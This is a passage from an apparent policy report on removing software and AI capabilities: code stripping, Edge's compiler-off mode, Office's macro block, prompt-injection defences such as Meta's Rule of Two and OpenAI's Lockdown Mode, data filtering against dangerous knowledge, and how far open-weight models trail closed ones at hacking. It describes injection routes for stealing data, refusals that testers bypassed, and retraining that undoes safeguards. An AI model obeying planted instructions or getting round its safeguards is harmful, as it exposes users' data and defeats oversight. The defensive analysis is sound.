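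Next the researchers had to decide which code was unnecessary. They turned 46 online tutorials into scripts that operated the applications as a user would. They also ran a program that follows links, one that clicks and types at random for hours, and a scanner that submits malicious input. They recorded every line of code that ran, treated the rest as unused, and removed it in two ways. Deleting whole files that never ran cut the code by 33.1% on average, and also deleting unused functions from the remaining files raised the reduction to 46.8%.

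| Application | Known flaws | Gone after deleting unused files | Gone after also deleting unused functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 8 | 10 |
| WordPress | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Magento | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 69 | 13 | 27 |

The more thorough method thus removed 39% of the flaws. The share ranged from 10% for WordPress to 60% for phpMyAdmin, depending on where the flaws were. Several of phpMyAdmin's were in special features such as unusual export formats, while most of WordPress's were in code that every blog needs, for example to log people in or handle comments. All three flaws in encryption code also remained, since these applications use encryption almost everywhere.

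Amin Azad and colleagues then tried eight working attacks on the stripped applications. Four still succeeded, including both attacks on WordPress. Stripping can also make the flaws that remain harder to exploit, because some attacks work by chaining pieces of code already in the application. The more thorough method removed all six known chains the researchers looked for.

Switching a function off protects less than deleting it. The researchers mention a WordPress donation plugin that attackers could exploit even after the site's owner had disabled it, because its code was still on the server. An AI model that refuses a task it can still do has a similar weakness.

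These results depend on what the researchers assumed normal use to be. They acknowledge that real users might need code that their tests never triggered, and they did not try the stripped applications on real users. Some of the deleted code was also harmless, such as the test files that made up to 15% of Magento's code. One way to avoid removing what somebody needs is to give users with different roles their own stripped copies of an application, as Amin Azad and Nikiforakis did in a follow-up, *Role Models*. An author's copy, for example, need not contain the administrator's functions.

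### A browser without its compiler

Removing a function has greater drawbacks when almost everyone uses it. *Super Duper Secure Mode* (Norman, 2021) describes how a security team for Microsoft's Edge browser tried switching off the browser's just-in-time compiler, which turns JavaScript in web pages into fast machine code moments before it is needed. The compiler is so complex that few people understand it. About 45% of the flaws catalogued after 2019 in V8, the JavaScript engine that Edge shares with Google's Chrome, involved the compiler. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had found that more than half of the Chrome exploits used in real attacks relied on such flaws.

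Norman expected that turning off the compiler would remove roughly half of the V8 bugs that Microsoft had to fix. It would also let the team turn on processor and operating system protections that don't work alongside the compiler. This partly answers the worry about displacement, because attackers who moved from compiler bugs to other bugs in the same browser would find those harder to exploit.

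The team measured the effect on performance with hundreds of laboratory tests that imitated real websites, and most showed no change. Where pages loaded more slowly, the slowdown averaged around 17%. Power use improved in some tests and worsened in others, and start-up times never got worse. However, scores on a standard JavaScript benchmark fell by as much as 58%. Norman had the impression that users without the compiler rarely noticed a difference in daily browsing, but the evidence for this was anecdotal.

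The experiment became a permanent option called enhanced security mode. Microsoft leaves it off by default and recommends a "Balanced" setting, which disables the compiler on unfamiliar sites but not on sites the user visits often. A "Strict" setting disables the compiler on all sites. Microsoft considers this setting unsuitable for most people because they may have to add exceptions to do their normal work.

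Norman counted bugs and measured speed, so we can't tell from the trial how many people avoided an attack. An optional mode also has a limited effect on total harm. If one user in a hundred turns it on, that person is safer, but criminals who don't care whom they attack can keep using the same methods on the other 99.

### The block on Office macros

Microsoft's restriction on Office macros affected far more people because it applied by default. A macro is a small program stored in a document. Accountants use macros to automate spreadsheets. For years, criminals also emailed documents containing malicious macros and persuaded recipients to click a button that let the macros run. In October 2021 Microsoft announced that it would disable an older kind of Excel macro by default. In February 2022 it announced that Office would block the main kind, written in the VBA language, in files from the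 internet. The changes reached users during 2022, with a brief reversal in July.

Criminals changed their methods quickly. The email security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while the number of campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files (files that hold other files, such as archives) rose by nearly 175%. Campaigns with shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%. At least ten groups Proofpoint tracks had started using shortcuts since February 2022. Wixey, of the security firm Sophos, reported a similar change in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, with fewer malicious Office files and more malicious archives and disk images.

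Some criminals circumvented the block on macros by putting documents inside containers. Office recognised a file from the internet by a label that Windows attached to it, and a document inside a container could arrive without the label. Other criminals stopped using macros and shifted to another route, putting a different kind of malicious program in the container.

The two percentages do not show whether the total number of campaigns fell, because each starts from a different number. According to Proofpoint figures reported by Computer Weekly, campaigns using VBA macros fell by nearly 50, from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022. A 175% rise in campaigns using containers and shortcuts would have added 35 if they had started at 20, leaving a net fall, but 70 if they had started at 40, more than replacing the macro campaigns that disappeared.

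Even a reliable total would count campaigns, not infected computers. A campaign can consist of a few emails or a great many, and one large group can distort the figures. For example, the use of older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active. No one seems to have published a count of total infections before and after the block. The block also can't directly explain all of the fall in macro attachments, because the fall began before Microsoft had finished introducing the change. Proofpoint attributes the shift to the announcements, which gave criminals several months to prepare.

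There is good evidence that the block stopped a large fraction of macro attacks (b in the formula for displaced harm) and that many attackers moved (d), but little evidence of how much harm they did afterwards (r). People may be less likely to open a strange archive than an ordinary spreadsheet, which would lower r. But as Wixey points out, archives can be harder for security products to inspect, which would raise r.

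Later figures suggest that attackers moved again, from infecting computers to stealing passwords. BetaNews' *Malicious URLs overtake attachments as top email threat* describes a Proofpoint report that counted 3.7 billion link-based attacks aimed at stealing logins and found that attackers were far more interested in logins than in spreading malware. The macro block may have contributed to this, but passwords would probably have become more attractive anyway as companies moved their files to online services.

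The macro case qualifies the earlier point that protecting a user depends little on what rival companies offer. The criminals could not make victims switch to a less secure version of Office, but they could try other ways into the same computers. A developer that closes one route therefore has to consider which others remain open.

### More ways into an AI assistant

An AI assistant's attack surface grows with everything it can read or do. Attackers can put instructions in pictures and recordings as well as in text, so each type of input gives them another channel. A connected email account brings in messages from strangers and contains private data worth stealing. Each tool gives the assistant another way to act, and some tools let it send data out.

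Suppose an assistant can read web pages, emails and shared files, and can send data out through web requests, emails and uploads. An attacker then has nine possible routes for stealing data, since any of the three inputs can be paired with any of the three outputs. Removing one input or one output closes three routes. Removing all three outputs closes all nine, even if the attacker's instructions still reach the model.

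*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) as "confused deputies by construction". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. For instance, the accountant's assistant is allowed to send emails for her, and a stranger's hidden instruction may be enough to make it send one.

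Least privilege is the obvious remedy but is hard to apply to an agent. A phone app has a known purpose, so its developers can say in advance what it needs. A language model can do so many jobs that nobody knows which tools it will need until the user asks for something. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) found that agents typically had access to all their tools, whether or not the current task required them. Providers were advising customers to enable tools only as needed, which leaves customers to apply least privilege themselves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent hold only the permissions for its current task and have them reduced or revoked when the task ends.

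*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested whether four models would recognise attacks and decline to use their tools for them. The researchers combined each of 100 harmless requests with five attacks, which gave 500 cases per model in each of two ways of working. When the agents decided what to do step by step, the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average. When the agents first wrote a plan, which made it easier to notice instructions that didn't belong to the task, the average was 79.05%. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at following complicated instructions.

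The attacks were carefully crafted, and the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer the newest, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an ordinary user of a current product faces. Still, a model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, however persuasive the attacker, and this is the main argument for enforcing limits outside the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) raises the related concern that, even without an attacker, an agent may choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. According to the paper, researchers have paid this little attention because they have concentrated on limits that the surrounding system enforces.

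The method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* partly automates the choice of which tools to give an agent. It shows the agent only the tools the task requires, and sets stricter conditions for tools that can transfer money or delete files than for tools that only search. A parameter, λ, sets how heavily the method penalises risky tools. A developer who raises λ gets a smaller attack surface but should expect the agent to fail more tasks, because some tasks require a risky tool.

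### Switching functions off for exposed users

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode focuses on restricting the ways data can leave. It follows fixed rules, so its protection does not rely on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI designed it for "a small set of highly security-conscious users", such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most people didn't need it. The company first offered the mode only to organisations, and began extending it to personal accounts in June 2026.

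Besides agent mode and live browsing, users of Lockdown Mode lose Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many web pages. ChatGPT also may not display images in its answers, because fetching an image from a website sends that site a request that can carry data. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the mode also blocks shopping agents and live access to outside services on personal accounts. Users keep memory, file uploads and image generation. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful.

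A personal user who misses these features can turn the mode off for a single chat. This makes the mode more convenient, but it also lets people remove the protection just when they want to do something risky. The old warning on Office macros had the same weakness, because recipients could click past it. In organisations, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, and the mode does not automatically disable them all. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, keeps its network access even when the mode is on.

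OpenAI acknowledges that data could still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of functions or new techniques. Researchers at the security company Check Point soon got data out through a function that Lockdown Mode had left on, and OpenAI then fixed the problem, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, published in November 2026. As with the macro block, closing the main routes had left a less obvious one open. But this time researchers reported it to OpenAI, and the fix did not require users to install anything.

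Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simpler way to decide what to remove. It lists three properties that together make prompt injection most dangerous:

- **A:** the agent can process input from untrustworthy sources.
- **B:** it can access private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable check.

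Meta's example is an assistant that manages an inbox. A spam email tells it to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. This works only if the assistant can read untrusted emails (A), access private data (B) and send messages to outsiders (C). The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read emails only from trusted senders, but then it can't summarise an enquiry from a new customer. Removing B means it can't see the real inbox, which is acceptable in a test but defeats the purpose of the product. To limit C, the developer can require the user to approve each message to an unknown recipient. The assistant remains useful, but the user has to read every such draft and may eventually approve them without looking. Meta recognises that danger, and also that approval does not suit agents that work in the background.

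An agent's properties can change as it works. It could first search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A developer can also limit a property without removing it. Meta suggests that a travel assistant could visit only web addresses from trusted sources, since an address the agent writes itself might contain the user's data.

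The rule is easy to apply partly because it ignores some dangers. An agent with A and C but no private data can't leak any. A planted instruction could still make it post abuse or submit hundreds of false reviews. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Meta's article gives figures for thefts prevented or for work users could no longer do. Norman's team at least measured how much slower the browser became. A comparable test for an AI assistant would run the same ordinary tasks and attacks on the full and the restricted product, and count how many of each succeeded. Such a test could show how well one product protects its users, but not whether attackers had started targeting other people or using older methods such as phishing.

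### When the user is the attacker

Meta lists "attacker uplift", the help that an AI system gives to someone who wants to do harm, among the threats that the Rule of Two does not address. A swindler who uses an agent to write to victims is the agent's user, so he is not tricking it into acting against its user. He can follow the rule by giving the agent only two of the three properties and still defraud people.

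An executive who turns on Lockdown Mode wants the restriction to work, but someone trying to misuse an AI model will look for a way around its restrictions or switch to another provider. Removing functions therefore protects the executive, but may not protect the misuser's victims.

The macro block resembles a measure against misuse in that Microsoft took a tool away from criminals, but it operated on the victims' computers. It stopped malicious documents regardless of the software used to write them, which makes it a downstream defence in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The developer of a voice-cloning model has no such control over the phones that fraudsters call.

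Some of the evidence does apply to misuse. In Amin Azad and colleagues' experiment, the attacks on deleted code failed. Leaving a function out of a closed AI product prevents circumvention in the same way, at least when the remaining functions can't do the same job. That condition is harder to meet in a general AI model than in a web application. A developer can remove a network-scanning tool, but a model that writes good code may be able to write another one.

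The macro case also shows how fast organised criminals can adapt. Many groups changed file types within months of an announcement, when the alternatives were easy to adopt and already familiar. A developer who withholds a capability should expect professionals to switch at least as quickly if an equivalent is on sale elsewhere. That expectation may not hold for a teenager or an opportunistic fraudster, because Proofpoint's figures come from groups that distribute malware for a living.

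## Tests of whether a capability can be removed and how soon others match it

Criminals can switch to an equivalent tool only once one exists. An open-weight model would not become that tool if its developer could remove the dangerous ability before publishing the weights. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, and have measured how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones. That delay is a rough estimate of the preparation window.

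### Deleting an ability from a finished model

It would be most convenient to train a model as usual, test it for dangerous abilities, and delete any that turn up. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets three requirements for such a method. It has to work on a finished model, withstand people who try to undo it, and leave useful related skills intact. The researchers tried existing methods on recalling facts and executing code, two harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. No method met all three requirements.

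### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the ability in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. Their full procedure had four steps:

1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology.
2. A simple program searched every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further checks.
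3. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and scored how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge.
4. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% of those from the final phase, which concentrates on high-quality text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents.

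O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one of the same design. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers also applied "circuit breaking" to the unfiltered model. This method, one of the better ones for models that have already been trained, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics.

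The researchers measured what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a second version in which the model had to rate each answer without comparing it to the others.

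In this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered the scores further. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps of retraining (each step is one small adjustment to the weights), but the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. Many companies retrain open models on their own documents and could disable a weaker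 safeguard by accident.

A determined attacker could do more than the researchers did. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can do that can probably continue for another week. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training material. The question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute.

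A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail again, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. This weakness may not matter much if the passage is easy to find, because the user could just read it. It matters more if the user has obtained specialist documents and needs help understanding them.

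This weakness could be useful for a closed service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A vetted virologist would then get a fully informed assistant, while anyone else who jailbroke the model would find that it lacked the information.

### Stronger filters and their limits

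Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, showed that a filter can be more precise if it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a history of a hospital contains two sentences of medical advice, the filter can remove those and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although commercial models are hundreds of times larger than these.

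Besides filtering the training data, a developer can train the model against the unwanted knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at medical text. To bring a billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

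Developers of biological AI models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which retraining Evo 2 on the missing genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Viral genomes are easier to obtain than a good collection of texts on weapons, so filtering may protect a language model better than it protects a model like Evo 2.

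There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about what slow retraining shows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering keeps information from the harmful data out of the weights, but doesn't determine how fast the model would learn that data later. Harmless text may already have taught the model much of what it needs. The paper also shows that rescaling some of a model's weights can change the speed of retraining without changing the model's answers. Developers should therefore try several kinds of attack when checking whether a filter has worked.

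Filtering training data is awkward for a restricted release because the developer has to train one model for the public and another for vetted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to get both from one training run by confining what the model learns about a subject to parts of the model that the developer can leave out. In tests at several model sizes, the resulting models had nearly the same strengths and gaps as models trained on filtered data. This would make it cheaper to withhold a single ability instead of a whole model.

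All of this work concerns knowledge of a subject. O'Brien and colleagues noted that filtering out toxic text had not reliably stopped other models from producing toxic text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Hacking also depends on general coding skill, so their results don't show whether filtering can remove a model's ability to hack.

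### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried it on a very large model. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. It also trained a version without the cuts, which makes it possible to see how much difference they made. These are the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

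| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the cuts, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor, and they removed only about a sixth of that gain. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one Moonshot published three months earlier.

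Moonshot's training method explains much of this. The company's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot did this across hundreds of kinds of task and reports gains in all of them. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, run programs, work out why an attempt failed and try again. It needs the same skills to repair a program, and K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a demanding coding test. Moonshot could leave out training on attacks, but leaving out training in these shared skills would have made the model much less useful for programming.

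Moonshot also started from a model it had already trained, so cutting data from the later training could not remove anything K3 had learned from its original data. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained each model from scratch.

The cuts served Moonshot's stated purpose, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash by 4.8 points and the released version scores below it. But they may do little to stop an attacker, who can download V4.1-Flash and get a model 4.8 points below the uncut version instead of 9.5. The four scores also don't show how much retraining would restore what Moonshot removed. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the announcement a launch post rather than a technical report, but also an unusually frank account of a company reducing its own model's abilities.

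### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Most developers of open models don't withhold hacking abilities, so an ability that one company withholds will usually appear in an open model before long. Researchers estimate the delay by running the same tests on open and closed models. For each open model, they find the earlier closed model that did about equally well and count the months between the two release dates.

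The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such an estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first part of the test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, analysing programs and cryptography. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally required a security specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

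In the second part, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without human help. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and recorded how far it got.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
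| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few simulations. A model may also get stuck in a simulation because it loses track of a long task rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

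AISI estimates an overall gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from just two models. AISI did not spend time getting the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused one of the narrow tasks, but AISI easily bypassed the refusals. Someone who switched from a closed model to an open one could therefore lose a few months' progress in capability but pay less and face less supervision.

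The research group Epoch AI reached a similar estimate in October 2026, using an index that combines the results of many cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3, then the best open model, a score of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They put the lag at six to seven months but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. For AI ability in general, Epoch puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other areas.

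AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the same weakness in the original Kimi K3 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The best closed models gained the most serious kind of control over the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

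The news site The Decoder offers a possible explanation for the uneven results. An adviser to the US government had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models. If those answers covered general knowledge and programming but not hacking, K3 would have learned less about hacking. Anthropic's restrictions would then have held back a rival's open model too, an example of diffusion of benefits. This is speculation, and K3.1 Pro's much higher scores suggest that any such effect was short-lived.

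In the joint test, the testers switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers of the American models face. K3 attempted every attack the testers requested, even with its own safeguards on. For someone trying to misuse the models, the gap between the American models and K3 may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

### Why the lag has no single value

The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. No model had completed The Last Ones before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. Later that month AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5, another closed model, in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Kimi K3, an open model, succeeded once in ten runs in July. If one success is enough, an open model caught up about three months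 after Mythos Preview. But by then the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven runs out of ten, so K3 was still less reliable. That may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying, though in a real network each failure could alert somebody.

The published lags also describe the past. AISI found that a model from June had matched one from February, but warned that this doesn't predict when open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Six months after that jump, open models still hadn't matched it on Epoch's index. Mythos Preview scores 165 and GLM-5.3 scores 160, while the newest closed models had reached 171. If the index is a good guide, defenders who feared an open equivalent of Mythos Preview had at least six months to prepare.

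An open model with a lower average can still be dangerous. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, but the fixes had not reached users. Because a flaw remains dangerous until people install the update, a six-month preparation window has to cover both repairing flaws and getting the updates installed.

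### Could older models have found the same flaws?

The lag matters only if the restricted model can do something that open models can't. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE argued that small, cheap models could already do much of what Mythos Preview had done.

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos and gave other models the relevant pieces of code. All eight models that AISLE tried, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was much harder. One small open model identified the whole problem and another came close, but a third classified the code as robust.

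Fort concludes that the advantage comes from the system around a model, meaning the software that decides where to look, checks the results and helps to fix what it finds. With a good enough system, a company could run a cheap model over an entire program instead of relying on an expensive one to pick out the right place. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it had also used various models to find more than 180 confirmed flaws in real software. Fort acknowledges that the experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting these flaws by themselves.

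The main objection is that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing the code. An operating system has a huge number of functions, and a researcher who knows which one contains a flaw has little left to discover. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this matters. Semgrep, which also makes tools for checking code, gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find it. The models were three then-leading closed models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each had eight attempts per flaw, for a total of 80.

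None of the 80 attempts was complete and correct. In three, a model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the problem. In another 18, a model mentioned the right function but put some other supposed flaw first. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. The three closed models then recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts, and Qwen did so in most of its eight. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult, and Google's Gemini missed it every time.

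These results weaken the claim that anyone with a cheap model could have done what Mythos Preview did. They don't refute Fort's point about systems, because Semgrep asked the models to find a flaw without giving them any software to guide the search. Semgrep also found that models did better when a conventional program first picked out suspicious places. So an expert team with good tools could probably have reproduced some of Mythos Preview's discoveries in April 2026, while an amateur who typed a request into an open model could not have. The restriction would then have withheld more from amateurs than from professionals, though professionals are the most able to use a flaw once they have it.

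### The cost of false alarms

Another problem with AISLE's first test is that a model that calls all code flawed would have scored full marks. A reader of AISLE's article gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions of the code. All six found the flaw in the original every time. On the repaired version, only one correctly reported no flaw in all three runs, and three raised a false alarm every time.

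False alarms take a lot of work to check in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which are flawed, and a model flags all ten along with half of the sound ones. Somebody has to go through 5,005 reports to find the ten that matter. A defender or an attacker may give up unless a machine can do the checking.

Mythos Preview's greatest advantage may have been that it could do much of this checking itself, since writing a working attack on a flaw shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, and concludes that the model was a major advance in exploiting them. On Epoch's index it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look almost as good because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos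 Preview. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview has an advantage in finding flaws. Organisations with access to the model reported many more flaws than before, but they had also started spending far more money on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

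This partly reconciles the two sides. In April 2026, open models could already help find flaws, at least for teams that could narrow the search and sort the results. They were much further behind at turning a flaw into a working attack. Three months later, Kimi K3 still failed on all 41 browser flaws. An attacker needs both abilities, so Anthropic still withheld something scarce by restricting Mythos Preview.

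### From test scores to attacks

Defenders can use a lag of six months to estimate when a capability may become available to anyone with enough computing power, but not to predict who will use it. Criminals may keep to methods that already work, or may already have the skill. Some may be using a closed model through a jailbreak and have no reason to wait for an open one. In the formula for displaced harm, the lag helps to estimate when misusers could move elsewhere, but not how many do or how much damage they then cause.

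The tests also leave out most of what stops real attacks. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their designers made sure there was a way through. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's one success that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help if someone had already given it access. AISI's figures cover only hacking. Other capabilities, such as imitating a voice or providing a method for making a toxin, could spread faster or more slowly.

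Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers, such as ransomware gangs that can change their methods in a week, adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals.

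In October 2026, so many critical software flaws came to light that some people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, asks whether this was when the risk from AI models began to turn into harm. Emergency security teams were under strain, but Lambert suggests the strain may have been a sign that the system was working, as more people and money went into repairs. The count of flaws also rises when a defender reports and fixes one, which prevents harm. Counting the attacks in which criminals used each model would be more useful, but a company has no record of how people use its open model on their own computers.

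## What users do when an online service restricts access

Tests of AI models can show when an equivalent tool becomes available, but not how many people would switch to it. To measure that, researchers need a restriction that affected some people and not others, and a record of what both groups did next. The best measurement so far comes from restrictions on pornography websites.

### Pornhub's withdrawal from US states

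In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check that visitors were at least 18, for example by asking for government identification. Another 24 states later passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of these states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, offered much the same content for free and carried on without any checks. Their owner is in the Czech Republic, and it was unclear whether a US state could enforce its law against a foreign company.

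*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured how browsing changed on about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to install tracking software from the research company Comscore. Many people get round a state's block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. Comscore knows where each device's owner lives, so it can still assign those visits to the right state.

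The researchers used a method called stacked difference-in-differences, which works like this:

1. Take one state and the week in which Pornhub blocked it.
2. Record how many minutes a week each device there spent on adult sites, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after.
3. Do the same for devices in states that Pornhub did not block during that period, and subtract their change from the change in the blocked state. This removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a holiday.
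4. Repeat this for each of the 15 states in the study and estimate an average effect from all the comparisons together.

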